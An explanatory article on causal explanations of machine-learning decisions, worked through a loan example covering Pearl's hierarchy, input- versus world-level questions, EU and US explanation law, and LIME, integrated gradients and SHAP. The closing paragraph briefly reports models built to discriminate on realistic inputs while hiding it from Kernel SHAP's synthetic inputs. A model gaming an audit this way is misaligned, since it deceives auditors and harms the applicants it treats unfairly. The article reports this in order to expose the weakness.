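# Causal explanations of machine-learning decisions: the questions they answer and how their quality is evaluated

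## What makes an explanation of a decision causal

A machine-learning model is a program that turns inputs into an output using a rule that its developers fit to past examples instead of writing by hand. Lenders use such models to approve credit, employers to filter job applications, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The rule often consists of many numbers, and reading them does not reveal why the model refused a particular person. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to supply such reasons, and European regulation has increased the demand for them. A causal explanation describes what would have happened to the decision if something had been different, such as an entry on an application form, a fact about the applicant, a concept in a text, or a part of the model itself.

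Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, dates recognition of the problem to the 1980s and describes a literature now so large that it relies on surveys of surveys. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) groups the causal work in this literature under the name "causal interpretability". It calls methods "traditional" if they describe how a model reached its decision on the input it had, and collects methods for working out what the model would have decided in a different situation, such as with another input or with one component replaced. One of its examples is a rejected credit application, where the questions are whether the applicant's race or gender caused the rejection and whether the system would have decided the same way had they been different.

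Moraffah and colleagues asked whether people can interpret each such explanation and whether it is causal. They could answer the second question only indirectly, because the datasets in common use, such as the records of 1,000 German loan applicants, describe people as they were and not what would have happened had they been different. An invented case avoids this problem because whoever invents it also determines the right answers.

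### One refusal by three models

A lender knows whether each applicant has a stable job and whether they have savings. Half of all applicants have a job, and 80% of those with a job have savings, compared with 20% of those without. Out of 100 applicants, 40 have both a job and savings, 10 have only a job, 10 have only savings, and 40 have neither. Having a job causes having savings, because people can save part of their wages. The two have no hidden common cause, such as rich parents who both find their children work and give them money.

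Model A approves an applicant if and only if the applicant has savings, Model B if and only if the applicant has a job, and Model C only if the applicant has both. One applicant has neither, and all three models refuse her.

The models are hard to tell apart from their decisions, because they agree on every applicant who has both things or neither, which is 80 applicants in 100. But they refuse this applicant for different reasons, so the correct explanation is different for each model.

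### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The usual way to sort questions about causes comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) distinguishes questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals, and gives each its own notation.

A question of association is about how observing one thing should change what we expect of another. Its notation is P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. For the refusal, the question is whether Model B refuses people without savings, like this applicant, more often than people with savings. The lender's records are enough to establish that it does, even though Model B doesn't use savings to make its decisions. Of every 100 applicants, 50 have savings, and 40 of those also have a job, so Model B approves 80% of the applicants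 with savings. It approves 20% of the 50 without savings.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would otherwise determine it. P(y | do(x)) denotes the probability of y when an intervention sets a variable to x. Suppose a charity gave savings to everyone who lacks them. Model B would still approve 50% of applicants, because having savings does not give anyone a job. The gap between 80% and 20% in the records therefore disappears when we compare do(savings = yes) with do(savings = no). Model A does not use jobs as an input, but giving everyone a job would raise its approvals from 50% to 80%, because jobs lead to savings.

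A counterfactual question is about how a case whose outcome is known would have turned out if something about it had been different. For example, would an unemployed applicant whom the model refused a loan have got it if she had had a job? Pearl writes such questions as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, when in fact X was x′ and the outcome was y′. Even a perfect experiment may not answer them. As Pearl points out, nobody can rerun an experiment on patients who received a drug to see how they would have done without it.

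Someone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions of intervention, and someone who can answer those can also answer questions of association, but not the other way round. Feature-attribution methods show which features a model uses by scoring each input's contribution to one output. *FADO* (2026), a paper on training networks to predict causal explanations, contrasts this with knowing which features to intervene on.

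The same ordering applies to claims about the inside of a model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. A researcher who can predict refusal from the numbers in one of the model's layers has found an association. This shows that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that it causes the refusal. If she overwrites those numbers and the refusals change, she has shown the effect of an intervention, but only for the prompts she tried. She makes a counterfactual claim if she says that a certain internal change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it answered. Joshi and colleagues criticise researchers for often having evidence of association but describing it as an intervention effect or a counterfactual.

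### Causal models and the three steps

Answering a counterfactual takes a causal model. This consists of variables, arrows saying which variable directly influences which, and an equation for each variable that includes background factors. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes the background factors as conditions for which the causal model encodes no mechanism. Once they have their values, the equations fix everything else. For the loan there are three equations:

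- job = U₁
- savings = f(job, U₂)
- decision = the rule of Model A, B or C, applied to job and savings

U₁ and U₂ are the background factors. U₂ covers everything besides a job that affects a person's savings, such as rent, habits, or an illness in the family. "Model" here can mean either the causal model, which is all three lines, or the trained system that decides on loans, which is only the last line.

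Because job and savings are both yes-or-no variables, U₂ only sorts people into types. Suppose that out of 100 people, 20 save whether or not they have a job, 60 save only if they have one, and 20 never save. Then 80% of people with a job have savings (the first 20 and the 60), as do 20% of people without a job, which matches the figures above. This split assumes that nobody saves only when out of work.

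The operation do(X = x) replaces a causal model's equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. The counterfactual Y_x(u) is the value that Y takes in the altered model when the background factors have the values u. These values are usually unknown, so Pearl gives a three-step procedure (abduction, action and prediction) for answering counterfactual questions, such as whether the applicant would have got the loan if she had had a job.

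1. **Infer the background factors from what happened.** She has no job and no savings, so she is not one of the people who save regardless. That leaves the 60 who save only with a job and the 20 who never save. The chance that she belongs to the 60 is 60/80, or 75%.
2. **Change the one variable.** Replace the equation for job by job = yes.
3. **Recompute.** With a job she would have had savings with probability 75%. Model A would therefore have approved her with probability 75%, Model B for certain, and Model C with probability 75%.

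The same steps answer the question about savings, which is simpler because savings have no effect on whether she has a job. With savings, she would still have had no job.

| | Approves | Had she had savings | Had she had a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | if and only if savings | approval | approval with probability 75% |
| Model B | if and only if job | refusal | approval |
| Model C | only if both | refusal | approval with probability 75% |

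Model A approves 80% of applicants when everyone is given a job, but with a job, this applicant's probability of approval is 75%. The difference comes from inferring her background factors, since her empty account is evidence about what sort of saver she is. It is small here but can be large in other cases. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, describes a fire that needs both a lit match and oxygen, each decided by a separate fair coin. Lighting a match by intervention starts a fire half the time. If we know there was no fire, the match and oxygen were not both present. Only one of the three remaining, equally likely cases has oxygen, so a lit match would have started a fire with probability 1/3. If the two coins always land the same way, no fire means there was no oxygen, so this probability drops to zero, although lighting a match by intervention still starts a fire half the time.

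The 75% also depends on the assumption that nobody saves only when out of work. Without it, as many as 20 people in 100 could save only while unemployed, out of caution, with nobody who always saves or never saves. The lender's records would look the same, and so would the results of any experiment that assigned jobs at random. But in that case, everyone with neither job nor savings would save if employed, so the answer for our applicant would rise to 100%. Depending on the mixture of types, the answer can lie anywhere between 75% and 100%. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove more generally that data of one kind almost never settle questions higher in the ordering.

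Karimi argues that explanations do have a ground truth, which is the causal model itself. He argues that anyone with full access to the true causal model could answer every core question of explainable AI, given some standard conditions such as the absence of unmeasured common causes. This seems right as an account of what a correct answer would be, but it is less help in finding one, because Bareinboim and colleagues consider it essentially hopeless to recover a fully specified causal model in many practical settings.

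Many philosophers have analysed causation counterfactually, so that one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) recounts how decades of discussion have cast doubt on every simple version of this analysis. The problem arises with Model C, which would still have refused the applicant if she had had savings, yet her lack of savings is surely part of the reason for the refusal.

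### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. A third quality, usefulness, is a measured improvement in what people can do with the explanation, such as predicting the model's next decision or acting on a refusal. Moraffah and colleagues' tests of whether people can interpret an explanation cover both plausibility and usefulness, since they include whether explanations match people's intuitions and whether people can use them to predict an output.

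Suppose that Model B refuses our applicant and the lender writes to her that the reason was her lack of savings. The letter is plausible, because people expect lenders to care about savings and the lender's own records show the 80% and the 20%. But the letter is false, because Model B ignores savings. If she spends a year saving and applies again, still without a job, Model B will refuse her again. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when a decision has serious consequences, as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation beside it for the model's real reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) finds the same imbalance between plausibility and faithfulness in research on the explanations that language models write of their own answers. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability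 with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) observes that a faithful explanation need not be plausible either. For example, a loan officer who heard that Model B ignores savings might well refuse to believe it.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg construct an example in which a system highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what mattered to a model. When the model's answer is correct, the system highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest, so they make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet they learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works. Good performance by users therefore does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

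An explanation can be faithful without being useful. A printout of every calculation that a large network performs on one application would be completely accurate, but no applicant could do anything with it.

Researchers can study plausibility and usefulness by showing explanations to people. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, they cannot study faithfulness this way, because someone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers also cannot observe a large model's reasoning directly, so they rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out and will therefore be wrong for some inputs. They would rather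 researchers report how faithful an explanation is, and where, than simply pass or fail it. For example, "Savings decide the matter" is true of Model C only for the 50 applicants in 100 who have a job.

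## Deciding which causal question is being asked

Model A approves applicants who have savings and does not use information about whether they have a job. Our applicant has neither, and she wants to know whether being out of work caused her refusal. The lender's programmer says it did not, because Model A still refuses her if he changes the job entry on her form from "no" to "yes". A debt adviser says it probably did, because with a job she would most likely have had savings. Both are right, but they answer different questions. "What caused this decision?" can mean several things, depending on what we imagine changing, what we imagine it changing to, and whether we are asking about one applicant or many.

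### Changing the entry or changing the fact

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's true features from the inputs to the algorithm. The two normally have the same values, but someone can change an input without changing the true feature. In the loan example, having a job affects whether the applicant has savings, and each of these facts determines an entry on her form, but the model receives only the entries.

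An input-level question is about what happens to the output if someone changes a number fed to the model and leaves the other inputs alone. A world-level question is about what happens if the fact about the person changes, along with everything that depends on it. Write f(job, savings) for the decision that a model makes from the two entries. The programmer and the adviser have each replaced "no job" by "job", but they put different things in the second place:

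- **Input level:** f(yes, no), because the savings entry stays as it was.
- **World level:** f(yes, S), where S is whether she would have had savings if she had had a job.

For Model A, the first is a refusal and the second is an approval with probability 75%, as calculated earlier. Model C, which requires both, gives the same two results. Model B uses only the job, so it would approve her either way. For a change in savings, the two levels agree in all three models, because savings do not affect whether she has a job. The two levels can differ only when the changed fact influences another input that the model uses.

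The world-level effect can also be the smaller one. A hardship fund might lend only to people who have a job but no savings. If the programmer changed our applicant's job entry, the fund's model would certainly approve her. But if she really had a job, she would have savings with probability 75%, so her chance of approval would be 25%.

Input-level questions are much easier to answer than world-level ones. Janzing and colleagues point out that answering them requires knowing only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. The programmer can find the answer by running the model on the altered form. The adviser needs a causal model of how people work and save, and her 75% depends on the earlier assumption about who saves, which she cannot confirm from the lender's records. Anyone who gives a world-level answer should therefore state the assumptions behind it.

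Input-level answers also have practical uses. Suppose the applicant has savings but a clerk left them off the form. Correcting the mistake changes only that entry, so she needs to know whether Model A would have approved her with the entry corrected, and it would have.

Neither kind of question is about the causes of whatever the model predicts. Janzing and colleagues note that the predicted attribute may cause the features. For example, a program might diagnose flu from a patient's recorded temperature. Flu causes the fever, but the recorded temperature causes the program's output. Warming the thermometer would change the diagnosis without giving the patient flu. Similarly, explaining why a model refused a loan does not explain why some borrowers fail to repay.

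Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, argue for world-level explanations. They criticise explanations based on the smallest input change that would reverse an algorithm's decision, because real attributes depend on one another and such a change may not correspond to anything a person could do. This is a good objection to giving the programmer's answer to someone who wants to know how to get a loan, but not to using that answer to find a bug. Janzing and colleagues state that they are discussing the technical system, not the relations between features in the outside world, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

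The world-level question also covers attributes that the model never receives. Suppose that the lender does not ask about sex, but local employers prefer to hire men. The programmer has no entry for sex to change, so its input-level effect is zero. But a man with our applicant's background might have had a job and, through it, savings. Galhotra and colleagues measure the influence of any attribute in the causal model, whether or not it is an input to the algorithm. Someone auditing the lender for discrimination may want to know both effects, since the input-level effect concerns whether the lender uses sex and the world-level effect concerns whether its decisions pass on a disadvantage from elsewhere. Whether passing on such a disadvantage counts as discrimination is a legal question that the calculation cannot settle.

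### Compared with what

A cause makes a difference relative to some alternative. Galhotra and colleagues named their system LEWIS after the philosopher David Lewis, and they quote his question of why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. An invitation from Melbourne would answer this question, but a love of travel would not, because it would explain a trip to Oxford equally well. Philosophers call an alternative that did not happen, such as the trip to Oxford, a "foil".

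Their system produces explanations from a template with slots for an alternative attribute value and an alternative decision. For our applicant, the explanation would be that an applicant with no job whom Model A refused would have had a 75% chance of approval if she had had a job. In their own example, which uses the German loan data, an applicant called Maeve would have had a 28% chance of approval if the purpose of her loan had been furniture. A different purpose could give a different probability, so it would be a mistake to report 28% as the effect of "purpose" in general.

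A yes-or-no attribute has only one alternative, so it is easy to overlook that the answer depends on the alternative chosen. Suppose instead that the form records savings in euros, that Model A approves anyone with at least €2,000, and that our applicant has no savings. She would still have been rejected with €500 but approved with €5,000, so whether her lack of savings made a difference depends on which amount it is compared with.

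The answer also depends on which alternative outcome the refusal is compared with. If the lender can approve an application, refuse it, or pass it to a member of staff, then "why did the model refuse her application instead of approving it?" and "why did the model refuse her application instead of passing it to staff?" may have different answers. For example, she might have had too little in savings to be approved, while a missing document kept her application from being passed to staff.

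Many explanation methods compare the whole application with a reference and divide the difference in results among the entries. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, our applicant's result under Model A is 1 lower than that of an applicant with both a job and savings, and 0.5 lower than the average over all applicants. It is the same as that of an applicant with only a job, so that comparison leaves nothing to explain. Janzing and colleagues focus on comparison with the average, which they consider particularly helpful for understanding why an unusual case received an unusual output.

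The choice of reference can change which entry seems to matter more. For example, a score might add two entries, each worth 1 or 2 points, and an applicant might have 2 points on both. If she is compared with someone who has 1 point on both, each entry contributes 1 point to the difference. She could also be compared with the average applicant. If 90% of applicants have 2 points on the first entry and only 10% have 2 points on the second, the averages are 1.9 and 1.1. Her total of 4 is then 1 point above the average total of 3, and the first entry contributes 0.1 of that point while the second contributes 0.9.

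Janzing and colleagues take this kind of example from Sundararajan and Najmi, who thought the unequal shares were a defect because the score treats both entries alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value farther from its own average should get more of the credit for a departure from the average. They seem right, provided the explanation makes clear that it compares her with the average. A reader who did not know this would conclude that the score gives the second entry nine times the weight of the first.

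### One applicant or all applicants

If everyone had a job, Model A would approve 80% of applicants instead of 50%. This is an average, and the figure can differ for a smaller group, as it does for our applicant. Of every 100 applicants, Model A refuses 50, of whom 10 have a job and 40 do not. Giving everyone a job would change nothing for the 10 who already have one. With a job, 30 of the other 40 would have had savings and been approved. The effect of jobs on Model A's decisions therefore has at least three correct descriptions. If everyone had a job, Model A would approve 80% of all applicants, 60% of those it now refuses, and 75% of those it now refuses who, like our applicant, have no job.

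An average can also show a gain even when some people lose. The rise from 50 approvals to 80 could mean that 30 applicants gain and none lose. But if some people save only when they are out of work, as many as 40 could gain while 10 lose, and the rise would be the same. Someone planning a policy might care only about the total, but the 10 who lose would also care about their own outcomes.

Galhotra and colleagues use the length of a loan to show why the individual question is harder. In their causal diagram, age and gender are the only common causes to account for, so a lender can estimate from its records what share of applicants would be approved if everyone chose to repay over 24 months. But the lender generally cannot tell from those records how many of the people already refused would have been approved with a 24-month loan, because their refusal is evidence about their background factors.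 Galhotra and colleagues give conditions under which the records are enough to determine the answer or at least put limits on it.

Their system also explains decisions for subgroups of the population. In the German data, for example, it finds that a better checking-account status is more likely to reverse a refusal for men than for women. An auditor who looked only at the population average could miss this difference, and an explanation for a single applicant could not reveal it.

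### A feature, a concept or a part of the model

So far we have changed either an entry on a form or the fact behind it, which does not work well for a model that reads text. Suppose the lender asks our applicant for a letter instead of a form. Her employment is no longer a single input, because a letter can convey it by mentioning shifts, a manager or a pay slip. Deleting the word "manager" tests only the effect of that word. Testing the effect of the concept of having a job requires another version of the letter in which the writer's employment is different and everything else is as similar as possible. Whether to keep her savings the same is again a choice between levels, since an employed writer would more often mention savings.

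A developer may instead want to change the model. Model C has a job condition and a savings condition. Removing the job condition turns it into Model A, and removing the savings condition turns it into Model B. Our applicant is still refused after either change. An applicant with only a job is approved once the savings condition is removed, so that condition is why Model C refuses her. Overwriting the numbers in one layer of a neural network is the same kind of change.

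Moraffah and colleagues also include questions about how the developers trained the model. A developer could ask whether Model A would have refused this applicant if a particular past borrower had been missing from the training data. The developer could find out directly by removing that borrower and retraining the model, but repeating this for every borrower takes a lot of computation. Moraffah and colleagues describe influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates the effect of removing a borrower without retraining. The answer may help to trace a bad rule to bad records, but it is little help to a person deciding what to do about a refusal.

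### Choosing the question

The right question depends on what the person asking intends to do with the answer. The table gives the quantity that answers each of the main questions, with values for our applicant and Model A where the example supplies them.

| Question | Quantity that answers it | Who would ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Would the model have decided differently with another value in this field? | Output with the entry changed, compared with the actual output. Job entry: no change. Savings entry: approval. | Developer debugging the model, or an applicant whose file contains an error |
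| Would I have been approved if this fact about me had been different? | Probability of approval after changing the fact, given everything known about this person. Job: 75%. | Refused applicant |
| Why is this result so far from the usual one? | Actual output minus the average output, divided among the entries. Total to divide: −0.5. | Developer examining an unusual case |
| How much does this fact affect decisions overall? | Approval rate if everyone had the attribute, minus the rate if nobody did. Job: 80% − 20% = 60 points. | Regulator |
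| Does the model itself use a protected attribute? | Change in output when only that entry changes | Auditor of discrimination |
| Would this person have been approved if she had been a man? | Probability of approval after changing sex and whatever depends on it, given everything known about her | Auditor of discrimination |
| Does it matter what the letter says about employment? | Average change in output between versions of letters that differ in this concept | Developer or auditor of a text-reading model |
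| Which part of the model produces the refusal? | Output with that part altered, compared with the actual output | Developer |

Two methods that answer questions from different rows can disagree without either being wrong. Before comparing explanations, it is worth checking that they use the same alternative, and that both concern the entry in the file or both concern the fact it records. An applicant may also need answers from more than one row. She might first want to know whether her file contains a decisive error and, if not, what change in her circumstances would help.

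### What the law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation of an automated credit decision must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court handling the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

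An expert appointed by that court wanted the company to disclose the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of other scores from the surrounding year, so that CK could check the company's explanation. The Court of Justice settled on a less technical explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because the person must be able to understand the explanation.

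The Court adds in its judgment that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far her result would have changed if the system had used different personal data. This permits a counterfactual explanation but does not require one. The wording comes closest to the input-level question about a single case, because it concerns changes to the data the system used. That question also suits the purpose the Court gives for the right, which is to let people state their view of a decision and contest it. Someone contesting a decision needs to know what the system did with her data, whereas planning a better application requires a world-level answer.

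The judgment does not specify which variations a company should report. If the lender used Model C and reported only single changes, it could truthfully tell our applicant that changing either her job entry or her savings entry alone would not have changed the result. She might conclude that neither entry mattered. The lender would have to vary both together to show her why Model C refused her.

Under a separate right in the EU's AI Act, people affected by certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The phrase "role of the AI system" suggests a question about one part of a larger procedure, such as whether a loan officer would have decided differently if the system had given a different output. The "main elements" are closer to the input-level question,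 though the article mentions no alternative to compare them with.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The privacy law covers fully automated decisions, so Article 86 probably adds most for decisions in which a person uses the system's output. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because of this restriction and because it covers only high-risk systems.

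It is less clear when lenders must comply. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved the start of the main rules to 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk systems that Article 86 covers. This group includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. However, the postponement applies only to three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its wording the article has applied since August 2026.

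But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, and Article 86 depends on that classification. The amended Act also exempts many systems put on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A private lender could therefore argue that it does not have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation before December 2027, and possibly not afterwards if it makes no significant design changes to an existing system. The amendment does not address this argument directly.

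In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required lenders to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit, either in the refusal notice or on request. Its official commentary requires these to be factors that the lender actually considered, but does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For scoring systems, the commentary lets lenders find these factors by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants. The two comparisons can identify different factors, so the lender has some choice over the reasons it reports.

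This comes closest to the input-level question with a group of other applicants as the alternative. It does not require the lender to say what would have reversed the decision. If Model A refused our applicant, "no savings" would be an accurate reason. "No job" would not be, because Model A does not use employment, even though having a job would probably have got her the loan.

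## Why a feature-attribution score is not yet a causal answer

A lender that has to give its main reasons for refusing a loan could use feature-attribution software, which scores every entry on the application form. A large negative score for savings can mean that the applicant's lack of savings caused the refusal, but that depends on how the software calculated the score, especially how it handled entries it treated as missing.

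### LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple one. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the results, giving more importance to copies close to the original and penalising sums that use many features. The weights in this sum are the scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users tend to overlook several sources of uncertainty in this procedure. The scores also depend on what counts as close. The loan form has only four possible versions, and Model C approves only the one with both a job and savings. If LIME counted all four versions equally and used no penalty, it would give each entry a score of 0.5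 for our applicant. If it gave almost no importance to the version with both entries changed, both scores would be close to 0.

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), works for models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs. It starts from a reference input x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way:

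score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Suppose a credit score is a job rating multiplied by a savings rating, both between 0 and 1, and our applicant has 0 on both. If we compare her with someone who has 1 on both, each rating's attribution is −0.5. If we compare her with someone who has 1 for job and 0 for savings, and so the same credit score as her, each attribution is 0. The method's inventors justified it by a list of principles that they believed no other similar method could satisfy. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that counterexamples to this claim have since appeared, and proves four corrected versions of it.

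SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, in every possible order, and each receives the average change in earnings at the moment of joining. In SHAP, the features are the members and the model's output is the earnings:

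φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, S is a group of features without i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are two orders, so each counts for half. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only this formula meets three conditions. The scores plus a starting value must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also show that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if it weights the altered copies in a particular way. But the proof takes v as given, so anyone using the formula still has to choose it.

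### Filling in the missing entries

Models A and B are programs with two inputs, and neither can run on one. To work out the expected output when only the job entry is known, the software has to fill in something for savings. There are two common ways of doing this:

- **Marginal Shapley values** draw the missing entries from their overall distribution and ignore the known entries.
- **Conditional Shapley values** draw the missing entries from people who share the known entries.

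Our applicant has no job and no savings. If her savings entry is missing, the marginal method fills it in from all applicants, 50% of whom have savings. The conditional method uses only applicants without a job, 20% of whom have savings.

An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. Model A approves everyone with savings, so the expected outputs for our applicant are as follows.

| Known entries | Marginal | Conditional |
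|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No job | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| No savings | 0 | 0 |
| No job and no savings | 0 | 0 |

If the job entry comes first, the expected output stays at 0.5 with the marginal method but falls to 0.2 with the conditional one. If it comes second, the output is already 0 and stays there. The job's marginal score is therefore (0 + 0)/2 = 0, and its conditional score is (−0.3 + 0)/2 = −0.15.

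If the savings entry comes first, the expected output falls from 0.5 to 0 with either method. If it comes second, the output falls from 0.5 to 0 with the marginal method and from 0.2 to 0 with the conditional one. The marginal score for savings is (−0.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5, and the conditional score is (−0.5 − 0.2)/2 = −0.35.

For Model B, which approves everyone with a job, the two entries swap places, because 20% of applicants without savings have a job.

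| | Job, marginal | Savings, marginal | Job, conditional | Savings, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | −0.5 | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| Model B | −0.5 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.15 |

Each pair of scores adds up to −0.5, the difference between our applicant's refusal and the average approval rate. But under Model B, the conditional method attributes 0.15 of this difference to savings. No causal reading of that score is correct, because neither changing the savings entry nor giving the applicant real savings would affect Model B's decision. Savings receive a score only because an empty account is evidence that an applicant has no job.

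Under Model A, the −0.15 for the job looks more reasonable, since having a job leads to savings. But the conditional method uses only the proportions in the lender's records, and would have produced the same score if savings led to jobs. The software would need to compute causal Shapley values to account for the direction of causation, setting the known features by intervention in a causal model of the features.

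Janzing and colleagues show that a conditional score can be nonzero for an input the model ignores. Their example is the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which returns its first input. Both inputs are 0 or 1, each half the time, and they are always equal. Learning x₂ alone reveals x₁, so the expected output moves from 1/2 to x₁. If x₁ is already known, learning x₂ changes nothing. The conditional score of the ignored input x₂ averages these two changes, giving (x₁ − 1/2)/2, which is 1/4 or −1/4. The input the model uses gets the same score. Marginal values give the ignored input a score of 0.

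This is consistent with Shapley's guarantee that a member who contributes nothing receives nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the guarantee applies to v, not to the model f. In the conditional version, v changes when x₂ becomes known, even though f never uses x₂.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a formula for the size of the error when a model is a weighted sum of two features. If the features vary by the same amount, the score of an ignored feature is half the correlation between the two, times the other feature's weight, times the ignored feature's value minus its average. In the loan example, the correlation is 0.6, Model B's weight on the job is 1, and our applicant's savings are 0.5 below average, so savings get a score of 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.15, as before.

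Someone who reads "SHAP value" in a report may not know which version was computed. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by conditional expectations, but these are hard to compute, so their general-purpose program, Kernel SHAP, assumes that the features are independent and therefore produces marginal values. Janzing and colleagues think the definition is wrong and the marginal values are correct, and they wanted to stop other researchers from changing the software to follow the definition more closely. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) sorts the programs by what they compute. One version of TreeSHAP, a fast program for models built from decision trees, estimates conditional values, while another computes marginal ones.

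### Do these methods capture only correlation?

LIME alters an input and runs the model on the altered copies. This is an intervention, and it answers a question about how changes to the input affect the prediction. Moraffah and colleagues describe LIME this way themselves, which contradicts their claim that traditional methods of explanation "only consider correlations" and cannot estimate how changing a feature would change a prediction.

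In the lender's records, savings are strongly associated with Model B's approvals, so a method that captured only this association would give savings a nonzero score. But the marginal Shapley value of savings is 0, because the software fills in the other entry without regard to savings, and changing savings never changes the decision. More generally, Janzing and colleagues prove that the marginal version of v equals the expected output under do(X = x) when X is an input to the program.

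The criticism fits conditional values better, since they let an association between features affect the scores. It is also right about claims that go beyond the model to the world. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) found published papers that treat a score as the effect of increasing a feature by one unit, or as evidence of what matters in the underlying phenomenon. No standard method supports such claims without strong extra assumptions.

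Even at the input level, a score can obscure the causal answer because it averages over several interventions. Model C approves only applicants with both a job and savings, who make up 40% of all applicants. Our applicant has neither. Knowing that either one is missing is enough to predict a refusal, so whichever entry comes first gets the whole drop from 0.4 to 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each entry −0.2. Yet changing either entry alone would not have reversed the refusal. The software's runs on altered inputs contained this answer, but nobody could recover it from the two scores.

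### Realistic inputs and indirect influence

Researchers who prefer conditional values have two main arguments. The first is that these values can reveal features that influence decisions indirectly. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, where lenders refuse people in certain districts and thereby exclude a racial group without recording anyone's race. If race is one of a model's inputs but the model uses only the district, race gets a marginal value of 0 but a nonzero conditional value, which could alert an auditor to the problem.

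This is an advantage for detecting proxies, but the auditor could not treat the score as the effect of race. Under Model B, savings get a conditional score even though they have no direct or indirect influence.

The other argument is that marginal values can depend on impossible inputs. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model that uses a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. When the software fills in ages without regard to the licence, it will create licensed drivers under 16. The developers never trained the model on such people, so its output for them may be arbitrary, but it still affects the scores of ordinary drivers. Kumar and colleagues describe how a dishonest developer could exploit this. Other researchers built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones that Kernel SHAP creates, so that the explanations would not reveal the discrimination.

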